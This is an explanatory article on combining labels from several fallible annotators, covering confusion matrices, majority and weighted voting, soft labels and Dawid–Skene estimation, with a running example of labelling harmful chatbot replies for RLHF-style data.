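# Learning from several noisy annotators: confusion matrices, majority voting and the quality of human feedback

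## Several fallible labels for each item

Learning from several noisy annotators is a problem in both statistics and machine learning. Several people or programs sort the same items into categories and sometimes disagree, and the correct categories are unknown. The task is to infer the correct categories, or to train a classifier (a program that sorts new items) that is more accurate than the labels it learned from. Annotators make different kinds of errors at different rates, so a method that treats them all alike discards information.

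### From patient records to language models

The statistical work began in medicine, where clinicians make errors when they compile patients' records. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) gave a way to estimate each clinician's error rates without knowing the patient's "true" response. Their data come from five anaesthetists who graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. All five worked from the same written forms, and one graded every form three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) analyse these data again in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

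Paid online labelling made the problem much bigger. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, a researcher can quickly buy thousands of labels from strangers. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, report that roughly 25,000 Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 14 million annotations for ImageNet, an image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision. The researcher has little control over who does the labelling. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, list experts, novices, biased annotators, malicious annotators and people who answer at random.

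Companies that build language models now collect a different kind of label, the preference comparison, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to give preferred responses higher scores than rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods use the comparisons as a proxy for what people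 want, and an annotator's mistakes are recorded in the same way as real preferences.

### Three annotators and six replies

Suppose a company wants a filter for harmful chatbot replies. It asks three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, to mark replies as harmful or harmless. Here are their labels for the first six replies. A dash means the company did not show the annotator that reply.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
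|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | harmless | harmless | harmful |
| 3 | harmful | harmless | harmful |
| 4 | harmless | harmless | – |
| 5 | harmful | harmless | – |
| 6 | – | harmless | harmful |

The annotators agreed on replies 1 and 4 and split on the other four. Cleo answered "harmful" every time. Cleo may click the same button without reading, or may be the only one who notices subtle harm. Six rows are too few to tell which, and the company has no correct answers to check against.

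An *item* is one thing to label, here a reply. An *annotator* is whoever or whatever labels it, which for Ibrahim and colleagues includes trained models and fixed decision rules. The *true label* is the item's correct class. The methods assume it exists, but nobody observes it. *Redundancy* is the number of labels an item receives, three for reply 1 and two for reply 4. There are N items, M annotators and K classes; in the example, N = 6, M = 3 and K = 2. The true label of item n is yₙ, and the label that annotator m gives it is aₙₘ.

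A dash marks a missing answer. Real tables consist mostly of dashes, because having every annotator label every item costs too much. In one data set that Ibrahim and colleagues use for comparison, 762 annotators labelled 19,033 items. Filling every cell would have taken 14.5 million labels, about as many as there are in all of ImageNet. Software therefore often stores the data as a list with one row per answer (item, annotator, label). This format needs no dashes and, as Pullin and colleagues point out, allows an annotator to label the same item twice.

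Preference comparisons fit the same table. Each item is a prompt with two responses, and the two classes are "first is better" and "second is better". The idea of a true label is harder to apply here. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that an objective answer does not always exist, and say labels can be fairly subjective in medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic evaluation. An objective answer seems at least as doubtful when the question is which of two polite refusals is better.

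### The confusion matrix

A *confusion matrix* describes how one annotator answers. The rows always stand for the true label and the columns for the answer. The entry in row k, column l is

Cₘ(k, l) = P(aₙₘ = l | yₙ = k),

the probability that annotator m answers l when the true label is k. Suppose that Ben's matrix, if anyone could see it, were this:

| True label | Ben answers "harmful" | Ben answers "harmless" |
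|---|---|---|
| harmful | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| harmless | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Ben misses four harmful replies in ten but seldom labels a harmless reply harmful. Each row sums to one because Ben always gives some answer, but the columns need not sum to one. Raykar and Yu put the true label in the rows, while Ibrahim and colleagues put it in the columns, so a reader has to transpose the matrices from Ibrahim and colleagues before comparing them.

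The 0.60 in the matrix is the chance that Ben answers "harmful" given a harmful reply. This is easily confused with what the company wants, the chance that a reply is harmful given Ben's answer. That chance also depends on how common harmful replies are, or their *prevalence*, πₖ = P(yₙ = k). If 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, Ben marks 60 of those 100 as harmful, along with 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Then 57% of Ben's 105 "harmful" labels are correct, even though Ben mislabels only 5% of harmless replies.

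With more than two classes, the matrix also shows which mistakes an annotator makes. Pullin and colleagues estimate that when a patient's true health grade is 1 on a four-grade scale, the first anaesthetist answers 1 with probability 0.86, 2 with probability 0.10, and 3 or 4 with probability 0.02 each. Most of this doctor's errors on such patients are off by one grade, which the 86% accuracy alone would not show.

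The matrix simplifies by giving Ben the same 0.40 chance of missing an openly dangerous reply as a subtly dangerous one. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by borrowing from the theory of examinations, treating annotators as test takers of varying ability and items as questions of varying difficulty. This adds quantities to estimate for every item, often from only a few labels.

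### Slips, bias, spam and shared mistakes

Suppose Ana labels nine in ten items correctly in each class. Ana's errors are random slips that favour neither class, and a second careful reader would usually catch them. The single number 0.9 therefore describes Ana's accuracy completely.

Ben is more likely to miss a real case than to flag a healthy one. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, treats annotators like Ben as one would a medical test, with a *sensitivity* (the share of real cases he catches, 0.60 for Ben) and a *specificity* (the share of healthy cases he clears, 0.95). Systematic bias of this sort is common among experts too. Pullin and colleagues analyse X-ray readings by five dentists who looked for tooth decay. The first four were highly accurate on healthy teeth and worse at finding decay, and the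 fifth was the other way round. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay.

An annotator's bias does less damage when it is known. Ben is 12 times as likely to label a reply "harmful" when it is harmful as when it is harmless (0.60 against 0.05), while Ana is only 9 times as likely. Ben's rare "harmful" is therefore stronger evidence than Ana's, even though Ana is the better annotator overall. Ben's "harmless" is weaker evidence, because he is only about 2.4 times as likely to give that label to a harmless reply as to a harmful one, compared with 9 times for Ana.

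Now suppose Cleo answers "harmful" 80% of the time, whatever the reply contains. Raykar and Yu call such an annotator a *spammer*, meaning one whose answers are statistically independent of the true label. All the rows of a spammer's confusion matrix are equal and the ratio for either answer is 1, so Cleo's labels should not change anyone's opinion about any reply. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a spammer may be a bot or someone who misunderstood the instructions. For two classes, Raykar and Yu measure the distance from spamming with the score (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for a perfect annotator.

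Accuracy is a poor substitute for this score, as a fourth annotator who clicks "harmless" every time makes plain:

| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy, 10% harmful | Accuracy, 50% harmful | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Cleo | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always "harmless" | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

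When one reply in ten is harmful, the person who never reads anything is right as often as Ana. The score is also sensible for a malicious annotator who reverses every answer. That annotator has an accuracy of zero but a score of 1, because anyone who detects the reversal can recover the correct labels by flipping them.

Shared errors are harder to deal with, because they can't be identified from any one annotator's confusion matrix. Suppose Ana and an equally careful colleague each miss one harmful reply in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same reply about one time in a hundred. If both learned the job from a guideline that omitted dangerous medical doses, they may miss the same replies every time, up to one in ten. Their confusion matrices are the same in both cases. In the second case the colleague's label adds nothing to Ana's, yet their agreement looks like confirmation.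 Ibrahim and colleagues give similar training as one cause of such dependence. The standard models rely heavily on an assumption that rules it out, called *conditional independence*. It holds when, given the true label, one annotator's mistakes don't help predict another's.

### What wrong labels do to a network

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels in the training data. A large neural network has enough parameters to match almost any labels, including absurd ones. The standard demonstration takes a clean data set, gives a random fraction p of the items a new label drawn uniformly at random from the K classes, and trains a network on the result. Some items draw their old label again, so the expected share of changed labels is p − p/K. With ten classes, relabelling half the items changes 45% of all labels on average. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in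 Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that networks can fit such data even when a substantial fraction of the labels is random. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) credits the finding to Zhang and colleagues in 2017.

According to *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), memorising label noise significantly degrades performance on new items in typical settings. The damage occurs late in training, because networks tend to learn simple patterns before exceptions. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared real human errors with artificial ones on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that people had labelled, sometimes wrongly. The network overfitted the human errors more readily, even though the artificial errors had the same class-to-class rates. A likely reason is that people mislabel photographs that resemble something else, so the image partly supports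 the wrong label. If so, methods will tend to perform better with simulated annotators than with real ones.

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) found an exception in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* when they trained networks on entirely random labels with data augmentation, which shows the network altered copies of each item. Only the last layers memorised the labels, and the earlier layers still learned useful features. This helps someone who wants to reuse the features, but probably not a company whose filter relies on the last layer's output.

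An annotator's bias can harm a model even if the model doesn't memorise individual labels. A filter trained only on Ben's labels would learn his leniency as part of the general pattern, and more of his labels would only make it learn that leniency more precisely.

### Two ways to use the labels

*Two-stage training* first reduces the table to one label per item, then trains an ordinary classifier on those labels. The first stage can be a majority vote or a method that estimates confusion matrices, such as Dawid and Skene's. This approach takes little computation, and the company can change classifiers without redoing the labels. But the classifier is trained as if the labels for reply 1 (three votes to none) and reply 2 (two to one) were equally certain. The first stage also usually ignores the text of the replies. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) add in *crowd-hpo* that two-stage methods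 are typically meant for items with more than one label.

*Joint training* fits the classifier and the annotators' error rates together from the raw labels. The classifier predicts the true label, a model of each annotator converts that prediction into the answer the annotator would probably give, and training compares the converted prediction with the actual answer. Because the classifier takes the replies as input, Ana's label on one reply can help judge Ben's label on a similar one, even if the two never labelled the same item.

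Ibrahim and colleagues report that joint methods often perform better. On the six data sets that Wullschleger and colleagues tested, methods that learn from the raw labels could improve on majority voting in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. But no method significantly improved both F1 and calibration, the agreement between a classifier's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. The methods with the best F1 seemed to be miscalibrated, which matters if a company plans to block every reply that its filter rates as more than, say, 90% likely to be harmful.

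## Majority voting and the classifier trained on it

Majority voting gives item n the class k for which the largest number of annotators m answered aₙₘ = k. Of the six chatbot replies, it labels 1 and 3 harmful and 2 and 4 harmless. Replies 5 and 6 have one vote for each class, so the company has to toss a coin or buy a third label.

### How often the vote is right

Suppose R annotators label an item that belongs to one of two classes. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The vote is right when more than half of the annotators are. For odd R, this happens with probability

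P(vote is right) = Σ (R choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (R + 1)/2 to R,

where i is the number of annotators who are right and (R choose i) counts the ways to pick them. Take p = 0.7. Three annotators are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five annotators, the chances of five, four and three right answers are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 83.7%.

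| Each annotator is right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 15.4% |

If a coin toss settles ties, a majority vote of four annotators is no more accurate than a vote of three. When each annotator is right 70% of the time, both votes are right 78.4% of the time. This is a reason to buy an odd number of labels for each item.

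In the last row, voting magnifies the annotators' errors. This can happen even when annotators are right most of the time overall, because the formula applies to each row of a confusion matrix separately and their accuracy on one class can be below half. A majority vote of three annotators with Ben's matrix would catch 64.8% of harmful replies, a little more than the 60% he catches alone, and correctly label 99.3% of harmless ones. But if Ben caught only 40% of harmful replies, a vote of three annotators like him would catch 35%, and a vote of twenty-five would catch 15%, so buying more labels from such annotators would make the voted labels more lenient.

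The formula does not hold when annotators tend to make the same mistakes. If five annotators always give the same answer, their majority vote is right as often as any one of them.

### Giving better annotators more weight

Suppose one annotator, an expert, is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The majority vote is right if the expert and at least one of the others are right (0.95 × 0.84 = 0.798), or if the expert is wrong and both others are right (0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018). The vote is therefore right 81.6% of the time, so the company would get more accurate labels by using only the expert's.

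It can do at least as well by keeping all the labels and weighting them. Take the one-coin model, in which annotator m has a single accuracy pₘ for both classes. Code the two classes as +1 and −1, and assume that they are equally common, so the odds start at one to one. If annotator m answers +1, that answer had probability pₘ if the true label is +1, and 1 − pₘ if it is −1. By Bayes' rule, the answer multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by pₘ/(1 − pₘ). An answer of −1 divides the odds by the same number. Because the annotators err independently, these factors multiply, and their logarithms add:

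log-odds that the true label is +1 = Σₘ wₘ aₙₘ, with wₘ = ln(pₘ / (1 − pₘ)).

The best guess is +1 when this sum is positive and −1 when it is negative. No other rule can make fewer errors from the same answers, because this one picks the more probable class for every pattern of votes. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1981).

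The expert's weight is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and each colleague's is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Even when the colleagues agree, their combined weight of 0.81 is less than the expert's, so the weighted vote always matches the expert's answer and is right 95% of the time. It would take eight unanimous annotators, each right 60% of the time, to outweigh this expert. An annotator who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts for the opposite class.

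Plain voting can be a good choice even when annotators differ in skill. With three annotators, plain and weighted voting agree unless one weight exceeds the other two combined. An annotator who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, while two colleagues at 70% have a combined weight of 1.69. The plain vote is therefore optimal, and it is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the best annotator alone. The 95% expert's colleagues would each need to be right a little over 81% of the time for their shared answer to outweigh the expert's.

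If one class is rarer, the sum gains a term for its prevalence, which favors the more common class. Suppose 10% of replies are harmful and three annotators are each right 70% of the time. The prevalence term is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, and each annotator's weight is 0.85. Two "harmful" votes against one add a net 0.85, too little to outweigh the prevalence term, while three add 2.54, which is just enough. The optimal rule therefore calls a reply harmful only when all three annotators do, and it is right 91.0% of the time, against 78.4% for plain voting. Purificato and colleagues prove that, for equally accurate annotators who do better than chance, plain voting matches the optimal rule on every item exactly when the annotators' error rate is below the rarer class's share. In their simulation with a 20–80 split and annotators who were right 70% of the time, plain voting reached 78.6% accuracy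 and the optimal rule 84.1%.

"Optimal" here means making the fewest errors, with missed harmful replies and false alarms counted equally. The unanimous rule catches only 34% of the harmful replies, while a plain majority vote catches 78%. A company that cares more about missed harm should require fewer votes to flag a reply, which may well bring it back close to a plain majority vote.

With full confusion matrices, the weight of an annotator's vote also depends on which answer they gave. Ana and Cleo called reply 3 harmful, and Ben called it harmless. If Cleo answers without reading, Cleo's vote has no weight. Ana's "harmful" multiplies the odds of harm by 9 and Ben's "harmless" divides them by 2.4, so together they multiply the odds by 3.8. If half of all replies are harmful, reply 3 is harmful with probability 79%. If one in ten is harmful, the probability is 30%, and the best single label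 is "harmless", even though the majority voted "harmful".

All these calculations use accuracies that the company doesn't know. It would have to estimate them from the labels, as Dawid and Skene did for their anaesthetists.

### What voting costs the classifier

Even when every voted label is correct, training on votes has a cost, because the classifier never sees how the votes split.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, use a simple model to work out what is lost by majority voting. A list of numbers x describes each item, and a list of weights θ turns it into a score, θ·x. An annotator answers +1 with probability σ(θ·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic curve. This probability is 50% at a score of 0, 70% at 0.85 and 95% at 3. All annotators share the same θ and answer independently. In this model, the true label is the answer that most annotators would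 give if there were enough of them.

θ has a direction and a length. The direction determines which items score above zero, and so which class the classifier picks. The length determines how confident the classifier is. Doubling every weight changes no decision, but it turns a prediction of 70% into one of about 84%.

Given n items with R labels each, Cheng and colleagues compare fitting θ by logistic regression on all n × R labels with fitting it on the n voted labels. With enough items, both methods find the right direction. When the numbers in x follow a bell curve, the variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/R with all the labels, but only as 1/√R with votes. Quadrupling the labels per item therefore divides the variance by four in the first case and by two in the second.

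This affects how a company should spend a fixed labelling budget. If it keeps every label and the model is right, the variance depends only on the total number of labels, not on how they are spread across items. If it takes a majority vote, collecting several labels per item wastes some of them, and it would get a better classifier by labelling more items once each, provided that unlabelled items cost nothing.

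The slower rate comes from the items near the boundary. A training label helps to locate the boundary only if the label was uncertain beforehand. If 70% of annotators would call a reply harmful, a majority vote of 25 annotators labels it "harmful" 98% of the time, so the voted label gives little information about the boundary, whereas the individual labels would have shown that the reply lies fairly near it. As R grows, the vote stays uncertain only for items whose scores are within about 1/√R of zero, and these make up a fraction of about 1/√R of the data.

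How much voting loses compared with keeping all the labels therefore depends on how many items are close calls. Cheng and colleagues describe this with an exponent β, where the share of items whose answer probability is within ε of one half is proportional to ε^β. The bell curve is the case β = 1. With voted labels, the variance falls as 1/R^(1 − β/2). If β is close to 0, most items are nearly coin tosses, and voting loses almost nothing. If β is 2, extra votes stop helping. Above 2, they make the estimate worse, because the voted classes become almost perfectly separable and logistic regression becomes unstable. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only voted labels can beat these rates.

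Majority voting also makes the classifier overconfident. If each annotator would call a reply harmful with probability 70%, a vote of five comes out "harmful" 84% of the time, and a classifier trained on such votes learns to predict roughly 84%. The fitted length of θ grows in proportion to √R, so collecting more labels per reply makes the overconfidence worse. With 25 labels per reply, the prediction would be near 98%, and a filter that blocks everything above 90% would block a reply that three in ten annotators consider harmless.

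### When the model of labelling is wrong

These results assume that the logistic curve describes how annotators really answer. Suppose they carelessly click the wrong answer one time in ten even on blatant cases, so that their true curve levels off at 90%. Logistic regression on all the labels then fits a curve of the wrong shape. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated direction has two parts. One comes from the randomness of individual answers and falls as 1/R. The other comes from the mismatch between the curves and doesn't shrink with more annotators, so past a certain point only more items can reduce the variance.

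The voted classifier keeps improving as 1/√R even when the assumed curve is wrong. With many annotators, the majority almost always picks the favoured class except on very close calls, so the shape of the curve away from those calls hardly matters. Voting is therefore the safer choice if the company can't model its annotators well, though the predicted probabilities are still too extreme.

| | Variance, all labels kept | Variance, voted labels | Confidence, all labels kept | Confidence, voted labels |
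|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model | falls as 1/R | falls as 1/√R | correct | too high, grows as √R |
| Wrong model | levels off | falls as 1/√R | roughly the right size | too high, grows as √R |

This robustness depends on the model's assumption that every annotator favours the correct class on every item, at least slightly. A crowd of annotators who miss most subtle harm violates that assumption, and voting would entrench their bias.

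Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, strengthen the case for voting. The earlier results rely on convenient assumptions about how the items are distributed, and without them, training on raw labels can fail much more badly. Cheng and Duchi construct data for which the best possible classifier has a straight boundary, but a linear model trained on unlimited raw labels learns a boundary almost at right angles to it. This happens because training fits the model to the label probabilities everywhere, even when that makes the boundary worse. With voted labels, the same training method converges to the best boundary as the number of labels per item grows, because nearly every item is then labeled with its majority answer and the best boundary separates the two classes almost perfectly. The data is a worst case constructed for the proof, so the result shows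 that training a simple model on raw labels can fail this badly, but not how often it does.

Their argument also applies to other kinds of aggregation. They prove that when three or more options are ranked from pairwise comparisons, no convex loss (the standard kind, where every local minimum is a global minimum) that uses one comparison at a time can guarantee the right order under a ranking rule based on how often each option wins. Fitting the scores to win frequencies guarantees the right order if there are at least as many comparisons as options.

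### Experiments with real and simulated annotators

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on three data sets. The first, BlueBirds, has 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, each with 39 labels from Mechanical Turk workers. A pretrained network converted each photograph into 2,048 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 25. They fitted both classifiers with 1 to 35 labels per image and repeated the procedure 100 times. Both classifiers made fewer errors as labels were added, but the one trained on all the labels improved significantly more, and its probabilities were better calibrated.

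The second data set, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. All the annotators agreed on more than 80% of the photographs, so voting discarded nothing on those images, and the two methods performed about equally on the full set. The researchers therefore selected the 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. On this subset, with up to 45 labels per image, keeping all the labels again gave lower error and better calibration. The advantage thus depends on having enough disputed items.

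On both data sets, the researchers scored predictions against the annotators' own answers. This is the right test for a classifier meant to predict those answers, but it can't detect a mistake that most annotators share, such as mislabeling a grosbeak as a bunting, because a classifier that repeats the mistake gets credit for it.

The third experiment used the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 and a trained network with adjustable accuracy as a stand-in for annotators. In one setting the typical simulated annotator was right about 10.5% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten classes, and in another about 42%. Training on all the labels gave the lowest error. Labels from Dawid and Skene's method, or from GLAD, which also estimates how difficult each item is, led to fewer errors than majority votes did. But the simulated labels came from exactly the kind of model that the classifier then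 fitted, so the experiment tests the favourable case and gives little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

### When each item has a fixed true label

In *To Aggregate or Not?*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) study the same question under different assumptions. As a rule of thumb, they recommend keeping the labels separate when annotators are few or often wrong, and aggregating them otherwise. Their model assumes that each item has a fixed true label and that every annotator has the same confusion matrix, so all items in a class are equally hard to label.

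The comparison uses upper bounds on how much worse each classifier could be than the best one. Each bound has a term for wrong labels, which voting reduces, and a term for limited data, which can shrink if each label counts as a separate example. If three annotators are each wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they are each wrong 40% of the time, the vote is still wrong 35.2% of the time, so voting helps much less.

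The bounds give little support to the part of the rule about few annotators. In the formula for the limited-data term, separate labels count as extra examples only when an item has at least 27 of them. With three or five labels per item, the bound for voting is always lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that upper bounds need not rank real classifiers correctly, so most of the evidence for the rule has to come from their experiments.

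Those experiments included simulated errors on small data sets and on CIFAR-10, and real human labels on CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N. On two of the small data sets, with six and ten classes, separate labels consistently did better. On simulated CIFAR-10 labels, the winner changed from separate labels to aggregation as the number of annotators rose or their error rate fell. The two-class and human-labelled results were less tidy. These are test accuracies for networks trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

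| Data set | Wrong labels | Labels per item | Majority vote | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (1,000 items, simulated errors) | 40% | 3 | 65.75% | 68.25% |
| German | 40% | 25 | 71.75% | 64.75% |
| Breast (569 items, simulated errors) | 40% | 3 | 96.05% | 92.11% |
| CIFAR-10N (human errors) | about 18% | 3 | 89.52% | 89.77% |
| CIFAR-10H (human errors) | under 10% | 5 | 80.69% | 79.65% |
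| CIFAR-10H | under 10% | 49 | 81.66% | 80.81% |

The German results follow the rule of thumb, but the Breast result does not, since voting is almost four points ahead despite high noise and only three labels. On CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels are best, but the gap is a quarter of a point and their test, which pools three loss functions, gives p = 0.708, so the difference could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for voting's advantage of about one point on CIFAR-10H, with p = 0.033 for fewer than 15 labels and below 0.001 for 15 or more. The results on human labels therefore support aggregating accurate annotators' labels, while the evidence for keeping inaccurate annotators' labels separate comes mainly from simulations.

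Cheng and colleagues found the opposite on the same CIFAR-10H labels, but the two tests were very different. They used 441 disputed images and a simple classifier on ready-made features, and scored it against the annotators' answers. Wei and colleagues trained deep networks without singling out disputed images, and their theory treats the clean labels as the target. A method that reproduces human disagreement well can therefore do better than another method on the first test but worse on the second.

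The theories also seem to disagree about when keeping all the labels matters most, because they mean different things by noise. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, a noisy problem has many borderline items, a three-to-two split is a sign that a reply lies near the boundary, and keeping all the labels matters least on the noisiest problems. In the model of Wei and colleagues, noise means that annotators get clear-cut items wrong, a three-to-two split is mostly bad luck, and keeping all the labels matters most on the noisiest problems. Real labels probably contain both kinds of noise, since people misjudge look-alike photographs and also misclick.

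### Vote shares as soft labels

A company can keep the split without storing every label as a separate training example by training on a *soft label*, which gives a probability for each class instead of a single answer. The simplest soft label is the vote share, so a reply with three "harmful" votes out of five gets 0.6 for "harmful" and 0.4 for "harmless".

With cross-entropy, training on vote shares is the same as keeping the labels separate and using the averaged loss that Wei and colleagues study. The loss for one label is −ln f(k), where f(k) is the classifier's probability for class k. Averaging it over an item's labels gives −Σₖ qₖ ln f(k), where qₖ is the share of votes for class k. This is the loss for the soft label q.

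A vote share is usually not the probability that an answer is correct, though. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) spells out what it would take: among all questions on which 60% of votes went to the first option, that option would have to be correct 60% of the time. Five independent annotators at 70% don't meet this condition. If the two classes are equally common, the log-odds formula gives these probabilities:

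| Vote of five | Vote share | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 70.0% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 92.7% |
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 98.6% |

The shares are too cautious for split votes and slightly too bold for unanimous ones.

Whether a classifier trained on votes is overconfident therefore depends on what its probabilities are supposed to mean. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a reply harmful because it is a genuine borderline case. A classifier trained on vote shares learns to predict 70%, which is right, while one trained on majority votes of five annotators learns to predict about 84%, which is too high. Now suppose the reply is plainly harmful, but 30% of annotators carelessly mark it harmless. The right probability is close to 100%, so the 84% from majority voting is closer than the 70% from vote shares. That reply's labels look the same in both cases, so they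 can't be used on their own to tell which case applies.

The soft label can instead be the estimated probability that each class is the true one, computed from the annotators' error rates as well as their votes. In the simulated CIFAR-10 experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that soft labels from Dawid and Skene's method and from GLAD led to fewer errors than hard labels from the same methods. Training on every raw label did better than training on either kind.

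A company can always compute votes from individual labels, but not the reverse. Cheng and colleagues prove that voted labels don't even determine how much the annotators agreed, unless one knows how many annotators there were and how their answers depend on the score. For example, majority votes of 25 annotators who each choose "harmful" 70% of the time look just like single labels from people who choose it 98% of the time. Cheng and colleagues argue that data sets should include the individual labels as a rule. ImageNet's creators can't add them because they no longer have them.

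## Estimating each annotator's confusion matrix

Dawid and Skene estimate a full confusion matrix of error rates for each annotator, rather than a single accuracy, using only the labels. They infer these rates from how the annotators agree and disagree. If several annotators usually agree and one often differs from them, that one is probably making most of the mistakes, unless the others are making the same mistakes as each other.

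### The Dawid–Skene model

The model describes how the table of labels was generated. Item n belongs to class k with probability πₖ, the prevalence of that class. Each annotator who sees the item then draws an answer from row k of their own confusion matrix, so annotator m answers l with probability Cₘ(k, l). The model assumes that these draws are independent given the item's class.

Under this assumption, the probability of all the answers to an item is a product with one matrix entry per annotator. Nobody knows the true label, so the model adds up this product over the classes, weighting each class by its prevalence. Multiplying over the items gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole table:

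L(π, C) = Πₙ Σₖ πₖ Πₘ Cₘ(k, aₙₘ).

The product over m covers only the annotators who labelled item n, so missing answers add no factor to it. The maximum likelihood estimates are the prevalences and matrices that maximize L.

There can be many numbers to estimate. Each row of a confusion matrix sums to one, so with K classes it has K − 1 free entries. M annotators therefore require MK(K − 1) numbers, and the class prevalences add K − 1 more. This gives 7 numbers for Ana, Ben and Cleo with two classes, and 63 for five anaesthetists with four grades. With 1,000 classes, each annotator's matrix would have 999,000 free entries.

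Given these numbers, Bayes' rule yields the probability that item n belongs to class k:

qₙₖ = πₖ Πₘ Cₘ(k, aₙₘ) / Σⱼ πⱼ Πₘ Cₘ(j, aₙₘ).

### What a single weight misses

Suppose that 20% of replies are harmful. Two annotators each catch half of the harmful replies and clear 95% of the harmless ones. A third catches 90% and clears 98%. On some reply, the first two answer "harmless" and the third answers "harmful". The two products are

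- harmful: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0450
- harmless: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0144

so the reply is harmful with probability 0.0450/0.0594, or about 76%, although the vote went two to one the other way.

A weighted vote would get this reply wrong too. The first two annotators are right on 86% of all replies and the third on 96.4%. If the company knew only those accuracies, each "harmless" would divide the odds of harm by 6.1 and the third annotator's "harmful" would multiply them by 26.8, giving a 15% probability of harm. But the 86% comes mostly from clearing harmless replies, which are common. The first two annotators miss half of all harm, so their "harmless" should divide the odds by only 1.9. Their "harmful" should multiply the odds by 10, so a single weight per annotator can't be right for both labels.

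*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a similar case, in which two of three annotators choose a category but the model gives it a probability of only 11%, partly because the category is rare. In the harmful-reply example, the rarity of harm favours the majority's label, but the model still finds the third annotator's label more probable.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which Dawid and Skene's method beat a reliability-weighted vote by 3.9 to 7.0 points. The paper attributes this to the full error profile, but that seems doubtful, because its main simulation gives each annotator a single accuracy, so a confusion matrix could add little to a well-chosen weight. The choice of weights probably explains part of the gap, since the paper later recommends log-odds weights,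 which don't level off for the best annotators. A variation with biased annotators is better evidence for confusion matrices. When the simulated annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, the method's lead over plain majority voting grew from 6–7 points to 8.7–10.8 points.

### Expectation–maximisation

If the company knew the true labels, it could work out every confusion matrix by counting. If it knew the matrices, Bayes' rule would give it the probabilities of the true labels. It knows neither, so expectation–maximisation (EM) guesses one, computes the other, and goes back and forth:

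1. Start by setting qₙₖ to the share of item n's votes that went to class k.
2. Re-estimate the prevalences and matrices, treating each qₙₖ as a fraction of an item (the M-step):
   - πₖ = (1/N) Σₙ qₙₖ
   - Cₘ(k, l) = (sum of qₙₖ over the items that m labelled l) / (sum of qₙₖ over all the items that m labelled)
3. Recompute every qₙₖ with Bayes' rule, using the formula above (the E-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

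*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the denominator in the second formula as a sum over all items, which is correct only when every annotator labels every item. When many labels are missing, that version would make annotators who labelled few items look far less accurate than they are.

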